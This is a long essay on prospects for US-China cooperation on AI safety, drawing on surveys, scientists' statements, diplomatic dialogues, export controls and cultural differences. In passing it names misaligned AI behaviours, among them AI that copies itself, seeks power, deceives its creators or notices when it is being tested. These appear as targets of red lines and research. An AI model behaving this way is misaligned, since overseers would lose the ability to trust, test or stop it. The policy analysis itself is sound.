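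An agreement would also depend on whether people trust the companies that have to keep it. In 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 machine learning researchers for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They had little trust in Chinese technology companies to develop AI in the public interest and moderate trust in most Western ones, though little in Facebook. They trusted international and scientific organizations most. The survey took place before DeepSeek existed and before most people had heard of OpenAI, so the ratings of particular companies are out of date. The preference for international bodies may have lasted longer, and it is a reason to use inspectors who work for neither side.

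### Students at Tsinghua and Peking University

The most detailed survey of opinion inside China covers students at its two most prestigious universities. *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (Corvino and Li, 2024) collected answers from 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University in April 2024. Many of its questions came from American polls of 2022 and 2023, so the results can be roughly compared with those polls.

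| Question | Chinese students | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Pause large-scale AI worldwide for at least six months? | 35% for, 43% against | 51% to 61% for, 19% to 25% against |
| Should the government regulate AI? | 85% yes, 6% no | 55% to 82% yes, depending on the poll |
| Will AI do more good than harm? | 80% yes, 7% no | Not asked in the same words |
| Are you worried about AI's effects on your own life? | 31% worried, 49% not | 72% worried little or not at all |
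| Will AI one day be more intelligent than people? | 50% yes, 33% no | 67% thought it at least moderately likely |
| Could AI threaten the human race? | 17% yes, 64% no | 44% thought it at least somewhat likely |

The students were optimistic about AI and overwhelmingly wanted the government to regulate it. They were less willing than Americans to pause development and less afraid of extinction, though they worried more about AI's effects on their own lives.

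When Corvino and Li asked Chinese students what was most likely to cause human extinction, misaligned AI came last, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. Americans had also put AI last in a nearly identical question. But when the students ranked the dangers of AI itself, existential risk received the second-highest number of first-place votes, after surveillance and loss of privacy.

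Corvino and Li asked students whether they agreed that "AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States". About 61 percent disagreed, 26 percent agreed and the rest were neutral or unsure. Most of those who disagreed probably thought cooperation was necessary for safety, but some may have thought AI would be unsafe either way. The statement also didn't specify what cooperation would involve, so students could have been thinking of scientific exchanges. The lack of enthusiasm for a six-month pause suggests that many would not have wanted a halt.

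Americans, like people in China, appear to support cooperation in one area while rejecting it in another. In late 2023, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute found that 59 percent of US voters supported an agreement with China to ban AI in drone warfare, and 20 percent opposed it. But 71 percent of Americans disapproved of Nvidia selling high-performance chips to China.

### Sampling, translation and censorship

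Corvino and Li recruited students through Treehole, an online platform open only to current students at each university, and paid them between 3 and 20 yuan. Because students volunteered, the survey has no meaningful response rate, and those interested in AI may have been more likely to take part. About 60 percent of respondents were men, which matched the researchers' best guess for the two universities, but matching on gender doesn't correct for differences in interest. Students at two elite universities in Beijing also don't represent the Chinese public.

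Translation was another problem, because Corvino and Li could not translate "transformative AI" literally and instead used a common Chinese phrase meaning "frontier AI". That phrase suggests an advanced technology but not one that changes society, so a Chinese student might have pictured something less dramatic than an American did. Small differences like this probably don't explain an 80 percent majority, but they could matter more for a question about whether AI will surpass people.

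The effect of censorship on the answers is harder to account for. The survey was anonymous, but students had to give their WeChat IDs to receive payment, and some may have worried that the authorities could trace their answers. Corvino and Li identify the questions on regulation and US-China cooperation as the politically sensitive ones. On both, most students gave answers that matched the government's position, which could reflect either sincere agreement or caution.

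Two things suggest that the students were at least partly candid. Support for regulation was also high in some American polls, where respondents had no reason to fear the state. And the students' most common top concern about AI was surveillance and loss of privacy, which someone trying to please the Chinese authorities would be unlikely to choose. The answers on extinction and machine intelligence are probably even more candid, because in 2024 the party had no well-known position on these topics for students to repeat.

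### Wider public opinion

An Ipsos poll published in January 2022 found that 78 percent of Chinese respondents thought AI had more benefits than drawbacks, the highest share in any country surveyed, compared with 35 percent in the United States. Corvino and Li point out that Chinese optimism resembles opinion in the Global South, where people tend to see AI as an opportunity. If attitudes depend partly on a country's income, people in Japan and South Korea may have less in common with the Chinese public than geography would suggest, and people in India may have more. The poll took place before ChatGPT's release, when far fewer people had used this kind of AI.

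In polls by the Center for Long-term AI, a Beijing organization run by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, support varied widely with the proposal. Among Chinese respondents, 27 percent supported pausing the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and about 6 percent supported a six-month pause on all research into large models. But 91 percent wanted a mandatory framework for ethics, safety and governance to cover every large model used in social services. An advocate of a treaty could cite the last figure and an opponent the first two. Together with the student survey, the polls suggest strong support for rules and much weaker support for a pause.

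The same center asked students and scholars in AI-related fields about "strong AI", which covered everything from human-level AI to superintelligence. About 76 percent thought it was possible, but most did not expect it before 2050. AI Impacts obtained shorter forecasts in 2016 from researchers who had studied in China. The forecasts may differ because the AI Impacts respondents had all published at leading international conferences and many had left Asia. The short forecasts in the AI Impacts surveys therefore may not represent the opinion of Chinese AI researchers in general.

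### What leading Chinese scientists say

Several of China's most senior AI scientists have expressed more concern than the students did. Andrew Yao, for example, signed the red lines of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a post on the blog Logogram, tracks the statements of three others over several years.

Zhang Bo helped found the field of AI in China and is dean of Tsinghua's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. In 2022, before ChatGPT, Zhang told a conference in Wuzhen that people had expected to lose control of robots only once the robots were about as intelligent as humans. "Unexpectedly, we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary," Zhang said, referring to how hard neural networks are to control. Zhang has since said that machines more intelligent than people would escape human control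 and should be restricted. Zhang has also repeatedly called for international cooperation.

In 2015, Huang Tiejun, a professor at Peking University who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, was writing about machines that might surpass the human brain. Huang signed the 2023 open letter that asked laboratories for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. In a 2025 interview, Huang favored speeding up work on defenses, saying people should build stronger shields instead of blunting the spear. Huang hasn't renounced the letter, but anyone who cites the signature as support for a halt should also mention the interview.

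Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, argues that AI safety and capabilities should advance at the same rate. Zhou calls this the "AI-45° Law" because progress would follow a 45-degree line on a graph of safety against capabilities. It resembles the pacing that Amodei later proposed, but Zhou presents it as a research principle, not a plan for an agreement between countries.

Zeng Yi's group works on testing as well as polling. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, February 2026) presents a set of tests for frontier risks. Zeng was a senior member of the team, many of whom belong to the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment. "Superalignment" usually means keeping AI that is smarter than people aligned with human values.

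The Logogram post explains that Chinese scientists generally avoid contradicting party policy in public and may sometimes repeat a message that officials have told them to promote. They have more freedom where the leadership hasn't reached a firm conclusion. Some also have other motives. Zhang is chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products, and others may enjoy being seen as far-sighted.

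They are probably not saying these things just to impress foreigners. Most of the statements in the post come from speeches and articles in Chinese, for Chinese audiences, which nobody promoted abroad. Their institutions' work is stronger evidence of how much they care. Zhou's laboratory has one of the largest and best groups of safety researchers in China, funded with money that could have gone into capabilities. Huang has called for investment in managing risk to match enthusiasm for development, but the Beijing Academy has not produced much safety research.

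Joint statements by scientists from many countries are a poor guide to what any one scientist would support, since everyone has to accept the wording. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* summarizes points of agreement among AI researchers around the world. It suggests that racing may harm countries' shared interests if it leads developers to cut corners on risk, a statement that someone who opposes any slowdown could still sign.

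### Why the scientists and the surveys differ

Part of the difference comes from how people were selected. The Logogram post deliberately covers scientists who had spoken often about safety, so it can't show how common their opinions are among their colleagues. Famous scientists who think the danger is exaggerated have less reason to give speeches about it, so they are less likely to be included.

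The survey results also conflict. Researchers educated in Asia gave AI a median 10 percent chance of causing extinction or something similar, which fits the scientists' warnings, but the Tsinghua and Peking University students mostly dismissed the threat. The students may have thought about it less. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, people who had thought a lot about the question gave a median of 9 percent, compared with 5 percent for those who had thought about it little. But worry can also lead people to start thinking about a subject, and familiarity with AI doesn't always increase concern. Tsinghua students reported knowing more about AI than Peking University students did, yet fewer of them expected it to surpass human intelligence.

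The senior scientists' views probably matter more to Chinese policy than average opinion does, because China's leaders don't have to win elections and rely on experts to explain a technology that few officials understand. Worried scientists won official support for CnAISDA, but that doesn't mean they could persuade Beijing to restrict a Chinese company. They also have to compete for attention with ministries that want faster growth.

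Wider opinion would matter more once Beijing had decided to act. Engineers would have to follow the rules, and some of the students Corvino and Li surveyed will eventually run the companies and ministries. Their support for regulation suggests safety rules would meet little resistance, while a halt would need much more persuasion. In Japan, South Korea and India, where voters choose the government, public opinion could affect policy sooner, but there is much less evidence about what people there think.

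## Can people act on AI risk outside the United States?

Many people who want to reduce the danger from AI plan as if they could only influence the United States. When they ask what "we" should do, they usually mean the US government, American companies or the mostly American community that works on AI safety. They treat China only as an obstacle. In her 2022 essay, Grace called it weird to assume that "you can essentially only affect things in one country". She asked whether being in the United States makes the US government more likely than Estonia's to take your advice, and answered "probably on average, but not infinitely much".

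People who make this assumption could mean that foreign governments would stop them from acting abroad, or that they would be free to act but would have no effect. They could also think that acting abroad backfires, for instance because Beijing treats a foreign warning about AI as an attempt to hold China back.

### What Grace's emails show

Shortly before she wrote the essay, Grace contacted about a thousand machine learning researchers in Asia. Perhaps a hundred replied, and she found that "it was a lot like interacting with people in the US". Response rates to AI Impacts' 2023 survey were also similar, with researchers who had studied in Asia only slightly less likely than average to take part.

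An American with no official position wrote to researchers in Asia, and about one in ten answered. This is good evidence that outsiders can reach these researchers, but not that they can influence them. Grace doesn't say how many of the researchers were in China, or that any of them changed their minds or their work. Answering an email takes only a few minutes, and few machine learning researchers have a say in government policy.

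Grace says she is "pretty ignorant" about what works in any country, including her own, and would be very pessimistic about an outsider's chances of getting an Asian government to make them its leader. But she thinks warning people about AI is different, because if advanced AI is likely to destroy every country, a foreigner who explains the danger is telling people something they would want to know. This argument works only if the listener comes to accept the danger. A Chinese official who puts the risk of catastrophe at 2 percent may hear the warning and still prefer to race.

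A warning can also reach China without anyone traveling there. In September 2026, Anthropic researchers warned that increasingly powerful models could escape human control and cause human extinction, and The Straits Times reported that the warning drew attention in China.

### Could China propose a slowdown?

Grace also thinks that anyone who holds the common view that the United States would restrain AI if China wouldn't push ahead should be especially keen to talk to people in China. If that view is right, China could propose that both countries slow down, and the United States would agree.

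In 2026, China's conduct was only one of the things that kept Washington from slowing AI development. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee 2026) recounts that before Xi's visit that September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was also China's position. Neither government agreed to slow down. Trump would probably have refused a Chinese offer to do so, but his refusal would have shown that some Americans who blame China for the race have other reasons to keep racing.

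American officials might also distrust the offer, because China is behind in AI and could be seeking time to catch up. They would have more reason to believe the offer if it came with a sacrifice, such as a Chinese company holding back a powerful open-weight model.

Beijing has shown little sign of wanting to make such an offer. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies, and described AI as a "core sovereignty capability" (The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026)). But Chinese officials might be more receptive to a plan they wrote themselves.

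### The scientists' dialogues

Andrew Yao started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in 2023 with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin. Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist who has also won the Turing Award, Russell is at the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. The table draws on IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* and, for the London meeting, Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin on Preventing Widespread Harm from AI-Driven Attacks* (2026).

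| Meeting | What participants asked for | Whom they addressed |
|---|---|---|
| Near Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated action on safety research and governance | Governments preparing for the first AI Safety Summit |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines against AI that copies or improves itself, seeks power, deceives its creators, or helps with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction | Senior Chinese officials and chief executives |
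| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency agreements between countries, safety guarantees from developers, and research on verification | Policymakers, including former Irish president Mary Robinson |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Mandatory safety tests, and red lines that an international body could help check | Senior Chinese officials and technology executives |
| London, April 2026 | Joint efforts to prevent AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse | All states, particularly the United States and China |

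Western scientists have twice discussed the loss of control over AI with senior officials in China, which is strong evidence that Beijing does not shut foreigners out. According to IDAIS, officials at the 2024 meeting "expressed enthusiasm" about the statement. But IDAIS has an interest in presenting its meetings as a success, and the officials could be enthusiastic without promising anything.

The London statement is the most specific. Its signatories expected that within a year, people with few resources would be able to carry out some cyberattacks that previously only states could manage. They wanted governments and developers to agree on levels of hacking ability that would trigger testing and a delayed release, and to write these into a legal compact rather than rely on voluntary promises. They thought delays were especially important for open-weight models because nobody can recall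 them. This position was uncomfortable for the Chinese scientists because leading Chinese companies compete by giving their models away.

An executive's signature doesn't guarantee that the company will change. Zhang Peng signed the 2024 red lines when he was chief executive of Zhipu. By 2026, with its release of GLM-5.3 and its plan for a self-training model, Zhipu was moving toward the red lines on cyberattacks and self-improvement. A headline in Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, describes the release as staged, so the company took some care.

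It is harder to tell whether the dialogues have influenced the Chinese government. Several participants now formally help write China's standards. Zhou Bowen, who attended the Shanghai meeting, chairs a new AI safety group within TC260, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. One of his deputies is Wei Kai of CAICT, who signed the Shanghai statement. At the group's first meeting in March 2026, Zhou asked it to anticipate frontier risks and explore whether countries could recognize each other's test results. The other deputies come from bodies including the national cybersecurity emergency center and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, so the group probably spends much of its time on more familiar security problems.

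Companies and research laboratories also helped with TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, and the acknowledgments in the 2025 version list Alibaba, Huawei and many of China's most influential technical organizations (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Scientists who had taken part in the dialogues were therefore close to the people writing policy, and the framework paid growing attention to loss of control, as those scientists wanted. But Chinese experts read the same research as everyone else, and they might have given the same advice even if they had never met Bengio.

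The best evidence that these contacts have had an effect is CnAISDA, which Singer and colleagues trace to scientists who had spent years in international discussions. So far, those scientists have shown influence over institutions and language, but not over what Chinese companies are allowed to build.

### Private talks and a Beijing organization

Some contacts are much less public. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua's CISS have held Track II talks on AI and national security since 2019. R. David Edelman, who has taken part for seven years, discussed the talks in an interview with Ryan Hass, Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). They also discussed concerns that the United States and China share about AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological risks.

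Xiao Qian (2026), the deputy director of CISS, writes in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* that experts from the two countries discuss loss of control, cyberattacks, biology, the meaning of technical terms, and measures to build confidence between the two sides. The work on terms matters because the two governments used different names for AI in their statements about the incident channel.

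That channel is the closest match between what Track II experts proposed and what governments did. In May 2026, before Trump visited Beijing, Xiao recommended better communication about major AI incidents. Xiao (2026) repeated the idea on September 3 in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, suggesting that the governments start by naming emergency contact points. Later that month, the governments agreed to set up the channel. This sequence could mean that experts made the agreement easier to reach, or that Xiao knew what officials were already considering and argued for something likely to happen. Since the talks are private, outsiders can't easily tell which is right.

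Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organization founded by Brian Tse, does AI safety work and explains Chinese AI safety to foreigners. It publishes an annual report on AI safety in China and runs a platform that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. In May 2026, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. By August, its measures of risk had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed a key threshold. The same month, it published the main points from its Shanghai forum, where the speakers included Bengio, Zhou and Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy.

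The forum took place around the World AI Conference, an annual event with strong official support. Premier Li Qiang opened the conference in 2025, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), and Xi attended in 2026. An organization in Beijing can therefore discuss frontier risk with people who would probably never come to a meeting in California. It is still hard to link any particular government decision to Concordia's work. Concordia's clearest achievement is that foreigners know much more about what Chinese companies and regulators are doing.

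### Research across borders

Scientists can also work together on safety without an agreement between their governments. The United States and China produce more joint research than any other pair of countries. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the main source of foreign coauthors for American researchers on AI safety papers. China has kept that position since, although the figures leave out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete. Most American safety papers have no foreign coauthor.

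A joint paper can improve safety without changing any policy, if developers use its results. But it can also make AI more capable. For example, Bucknall and colleagues say that training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it both better behaved and more useful. They also worry that joint work could help a rival more than it helps the leader, expose secrets, or give someone a chance to plant a back door in shared software. They think verification methods and shared protocols are among the safest subjects for joint work. Tests of whether a model can help build a biological weapon are much riskier to share, because they contain sensitive knowledge.

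Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing shows how much a foreign institution can achieve in China. Bill Gates set it up in 1998, and in 2015 a team there introduced residual networks, a design that made it much easier to train very deep neural networks. The design changed AI research around the world, but it did so by advancing capabilities. Bucknall and colleagues note that American ventures of this kind also significantly boosted China's technology industry. Someone who wants to make AI safer by working abroad therefore has to consider which effects their work will have.

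The Singapore Consensus tries to direct AI research toward safety. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the 2026 edition, including staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. They met in Singapore in May and agreed on research priorities, such as tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested. They also gave more weight to helping society withstand AI accidents and attacks, because prevention had not been enough. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, one of which is that people should always be able to interrupt them.

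*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes itself as "not a policy document", and everyone contributed as an individual. It is therefore fairer to judge it by whether companies and governments pay for the research it recommends than by whether it produced a law. It is too soon to know whether they will.

The International AI Safety Report has more official backing. Governments at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, asked for a regular summary of the scientific evidence. For the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to an advisory panel. More than 100 experts took part and had full control of the content.

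The US government backed the first edition but not this one. According to *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (2026), Bengio said that American officials commented on drafts and then declined to sign the final version. He called the decision largely symbolic, and the experts published the report anyway. Scientists and dozens of governments can evidently agree on the evidence without Washington's signature, but they can't make anyone act on it. The report makes no policy recommendations, and in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, he said it was now up to policymakers to act.

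The report may still help the United States and China understand each other. Xiao recommends organizing their official talks around the report's three kinds of risk, which are misuse, malfunctions and harm to society as a whole. If Chinese and American negotiators started from the same list, they would not have to argue about which kinds of risk to discuss.

Some cooperation doesn't involve Americans. In 2025, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge and Zeng Yi launched a research network on AI development and governance (AIR Net, 2025). Networks like this can continue when relations between the United States and China are bad, but they are less useful for coordinating those two countries, which build most frontier models.

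### Legal and political obstacles

A Chinese law that took effect in 2017 restricts foreign nonprofits. To open an office in mainland China, they must find an approved Chinese sponsor and register with the police. For a temporary project, they must work through a Chinese partner and notify the authorities, and the project can last no more than a year. The law forbids political activity, and it bars unregistered groups from getting around the rules by paying people in China to act for them. Foreign universities have more freedom because separate rules cover their exchanges with Chinese universities, so a professor at Oxford can, for example, write a paper with a colleague at Tsinghua.

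The law against espionage is harder to plan around. In 2023, China extended it to documents and data related to "national security and interests", without defining the phrase. Someone who asked a Chinese company how well its unreleased model could hack, or where it kept its chips, might be asking for protected information. A limit on training would depend on this kind of information, but private researchers can't safely collect it until the two governments agree to let them.

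Working in China can also hurt someone's career at home. *China-related AI safety and governance*, a career guide from the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, warns that a long stay there or close contact with Chinese citizens could make it harder to get an American security clearance. The people who understand China best may therefore have trouble getting jobs where they could advise on it. China has also punished foreign experts, imposing sanctions in 2021 on the Mercator Institute for China Studies, Europe's leading think tank on the country.

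China introduced its K visa in October 2025 to let foreign scientists and engineers work there more flexibly and for longer. But Britain has required security vetting since 2020 for Chinese students who want to do postgraduate work in AI, and American authorities have increased their scrutiny of Chinese researchers. Xiao reports that Chinese and American scientists have fewer and fewer opportunities to meet, and that some worry that taking part in a discussion about safety will make it harder for them to travel. She suggests meeting online or in other countries.

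American researchers may also have to check Chinese partners against sanctions lists and make sure that export controls don't cover what they share. Zhipu, Huawei and SenseTime are all under US trade restrictions. Published research is mostly exempt from export controls, so writing an open paper together is much easier than testing an unreleased model. China announced its own AI export controls in 2026, which could add restrictions on the Chinese side, although Concordia AI doesn't expect them to end open-weight releases.

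These rules make some kinds of work impossible and others slow, but they leave room for the meetings and papers described above. The risk of backfiring is a stronger objection. Beijing's foreign ministry called the American slowdown proposals "fearmongering", and a Chinese official who already believes that the United States wants to contain China will hear an American's warning as another attempt to do so. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) describes the suspicion an American encountered when he met party advisers and laboratory directors in Beijing that year. When he remarked that Washington and Moscow had taken more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build toward nuclear coordination, his counterpart answered that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union".

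Everyone he met raised the same complaints in the same order, starting with export controls, which suggests they were repeating an agreed position, as advisers to the party might be expected to do. They were suspicious of American motives but still wanted to talk, and they then asked him to shift the conversation from competition to managing risk.

Foreign money could make the suspicion worse. If an American donor funded safety groups at Chinese universities, officials might decide that AI safety was a foreign influence campaign and turn against Chinese scientists who had become concerned about it independently. 80,000 Hours warns that in this field, one person acting alone on a mistaken judgment could do widespread damage, and advises people to consult others first. It also warns that someone who joins a Chinese AI company to work on safety might speed up the race.

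Outsiders can reduce the danger by letting Chinese institutions lead and by sharing evidence that people in China can check. For example, CAICT tried to reproduce reports of models attacking real systems, so Chinese officials didn't have to rely on an American company's claims. Outsiders have less control over the message this way, but it is more likely to last if relations between the two governments change.

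Few people have tried any of this. 80,000 Hours estimated that, as of 2021, about 100 people worldwide were working full time on AI coordination between China and the West. It expects a typical person who takes up this work to have little impact, but thinks a few could have a great deal. The lack of proven results is therefore only weak evidence that the work can't succeed.

### The countries that supply the chips

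People outside the United States can also try to influence their own governments, and some of those governments control things that both superpowers need.

| Place | Leading companies | What they supply |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML | The machines that print the finest features on chips, which no other company sells |
| Japan | Tokyo Electron, JSR | Other chip-making equipment, and most of the light-sensitive chemicals used in printing chips |
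| Taiwan | TSMC | Manufacturing of most advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's |
| South Korea | SK Hynix, Samsung | Most of the high-speed memory that AI chips need |

Any of these governments could restrict exports to China on its own, but they have mostly acted after American pressure. ASML has never shipped its most advanced type of machine to China, because the Dutch government has withheld the license since 2019. The Netherlands and Japan tightened their rules on other equipment in 2023, after negotiations with the United States.

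In theory, they could also restrict sales to American companies, which would make them the only outsiders able to slow both sides. They have strong reasons not to. The United States is a major customer, and Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on it for their defense. Washington also has leverage over the technology, since ASML's most advanced machines use light sources from San Diego, and American export controls can cover foreign goods made with American technology. Even if they did cut off new chips, the ones already in data centers would keep running, so the effect would take time.

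Chip manufacturers outside the United States could more realistically help carry out an agreement that Washington and Beijing had already decided to make. If the two governments wanted to limit AI training, manufacturers could help track new chips by recording where each one went. Taiwan would be a problem because Beijing claims the island and wouldn't accept its government as a party to a treaty, so the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC would have to take part in some other way.

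### Rules, tests and places to meet

The European Union can regulate any company that offers a model in Europe, wherever the company is based. Under its AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose a systemic risk. Its developer has to test it, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue and can order it to withdraw a model from the European market. CAISI has much weaker powers in the United States.

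The threshold is ten times the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training. DeepSeek-R1 would fall below the threshold, though the Commission can also designate smaller models. The act can't stop a company from training a dangerous model outside the EU or using it privately, and it doesn't cover military AI. A company could also keep a model out of Europe to avoid the rules. The EU has power over how companies behave in a large market, but it can't impose a halt. It is still a promising place to start for someone in Estonia, because Estonia's government has one of 27 votes when member states decide on EU laws, and it is probably easier to get a meeting with an Estonian minister than with an American one.

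Britain's AI Security Institute can test models and tell other governments what it finds, though it can't prevent a model's release. It needs a company's cooperation to examine an unreleased model, but anyone can download an open-weight one, so it could test Kimi K3 without asking Moonshot or the Chinese government. American and Chinese officials may give its results more weight than those of a test by the rival government, although Chinese officials could still object that Britain is an American ally.

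Singapore can bring people together because it has good relations with both powers and no frontier laboratory of its own to protect. It can host the kind of third-country meetings that Xiao wants. At an event covered in Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, wanted lasting institutions to continue such conversations. The UN has begun to offer such an institution. In the summer of 2026, it invited all 193 member states to Geneva for the first session of its dialogue on AI governance (Brookings, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026).

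The host of an AI safety meeting can't make the most important people attend. The 2026 Singapore Consensus lists contributors from government bodies in Britain, the EU, Japan, South Korea and India, but nobody from CAISI and nobody from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Zhipu, the companies behind China's best-known open-weight models.

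## Do cultural differences stand in the way of an agreement?

People who say that culture makes it hard to deal with China can mean that Americans and Chinese people want different things from AI, that they use words such as "safety" with different meanings, or that they negotiate and build trust in different ways. If the two countries wanted different things, negotiators might find no limit that both could accept. Differences in meaning or negotiating style would be easier to solve, because translators and diplomats could learn to work around them.

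### What people want from AI

In *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) compared 116 Chinese people, 127 European Americans and 105 African Americans. They started from research suggesting that European Americans tend to see a person as separate from their surroundings and acting on them, while Chinese people tend to see a person as connected to their surroundings and shaped by them. They therefore expected Chinese people to care less about controlling AI and more about feeling connected to it.

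Each participant read about one of six imaginary AI systems, which did things like manage a home, help students learn or find faults on an assembly line. Participants rated the importance of control and connection from 1 to 5, then chose between pairs of descriptions of their ideal AI.

| | Chinese | African American | European American |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control over AI | 3.72 | 4.08 | 4.21 |
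| Importance of connection with AI | 3.81 | 3.13 | 2.61 |
| Prefer AI with autonomy | 76% | 48% | 28% |
| Prefer AI with feelings and emotions | 82% | 44% | 24% |
| Prefer AI that sets the terms of its interactions with people | 52% | 20% | 20% |

The groups differed greatly in the kind of AI they preferred but much less in how much they wanted control, and the Chinese average for control was still well above the middle of the scale. Cultural group explained only about 5 percent of the variation in answers about control, so people within each group differed far more than the groups did. It explained 17 percent of the variation in answers about connection and 33 percent in a combined score based on nine choices between descriptions. On connection, the gap between the two American groups was almost half as large as the gap between European Americans and Chinese people.

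The Chinese participants were younger than the Americans and about 70 percent were men, but the differences remained after Ge and colleagues adjusted for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI. A bigger limitation is that the study covered everyday assistants, not AI that could escape human control. A person might want a home assistant with feelings and still want the government to be able to shut down a dangerous model. Chinese policy also differs from the preferences in the study. Beijing's 2026 guidelines for AI agents call for users to keep the final say, while about half of the Chinese participants preferred AI that set its own terms.

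People also cite the Moral Machine, an online game about self-driving cars, as evidence that countries disagree about how machines should behave. In *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), about 2.3 million people made almost 40 million choices about whom a car should save when its brakes failed. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number of people at risk, their ages and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. Worldwide, the strongest preferences were for saving humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be saved than old ones.

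Awad and colleagues grouped 130 countries by their answers and found three clusters. People in the "Eastern" cluster, which included Japan and Taiwan but also Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, had a much weaker preference for saving the young. The more a country's culture differed from that of the United States, the more its people's choices tended to differ from Americans' choices, with a correlation of 0.49. But some of the variation seems to come from institutions. People in poorer countries with weaker legal systems were more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally, perhaps because they were used to people breaking rules. Among the roughly 490,000 players who completed a survey about themselves, age, gender, education, income, politics and religion had little effect on their choices.

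Players chose to take part, so they don't represent their countries. The game also forced them to favor one group over another. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) let people choose to treat everyone equally, and most did. But the share choosing equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions when it was described less positively. Even if the differences between countries are real, the United States and China could agree to limit AI training without agreeing on whom a car should save.

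### What "safe" and "controllable" mean

Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) points out that English is one of the few languages with separate words for them. German, for example, uses *Sicherheit* for both. Taiwan also uses *anquan*, and there the word has nothing to do with protecting the Communist Party, so the emphasis on political security comes from the government in Beijing rather than from the language.

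China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that this emphasis makes Chinese and Western views of AI look more alike than they are. In the English version of their December 2024 safety commitments, 17 Chinese companies promised "AI safety and security", and some Western researchers took this as evidence of a consensus on catastrophic risk. But ten of those companies had contributed to the national standard that puts violations of "core socialist values" at the top of its list of risks. One set of sample test questions, partly written by an organization that helped draft the standard, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

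China Media Project asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programs for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models recommended none and instead praised the government's work, while Alibaba's recommended some but also promoted official initiatives. The sample is small, but the answers show how a model that passes a Chinese safety assessment may still be unsafe by the standards of a freer society.

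Chinese companies may still take catastrophic risks seriously, since a company can censor its chatbot and also test whether it could help someone build a weapon. Negotiators can avoid much of the confusion by naming the danger they want to test for. For example, "the model cannot copy itself to another server" is much harder to misunderstand than "the model is safe".

China Media Project also objects that AI that helps authoritarian governments control information is a catastrophic risk in itself. Americans who agree will see some of China's AI safety rules as part of the danger, and better translation won't change their minds.

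"Controllable" also has two meanings. Chinese officials have long used the phrase "secure and controllable" for technology that China can inspect and that doesn't leave the country dependent on foreign suppliers. Applied to AI, "controllable" can also mean that people can direct a system and stop it. An American might hear a Chinese official's call for controllable AI as a promise to prevent loss of control, when the official was also thinking about Chinese-made chips.

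### Two glossaries instead of one

The experts in the Track II talks between Brookings and Tsinghua's CISS tried to deal with this problem by writing down what each side meant. In early 2024, they discussed six terms, including autonomous weapons systems and human-machine interaction. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, they compared the definitions their governments already used instead of looking for a compromise. Each team then published its own glossary. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua participant, told China Daily that the exercise was also "about understanding why we define things differently".

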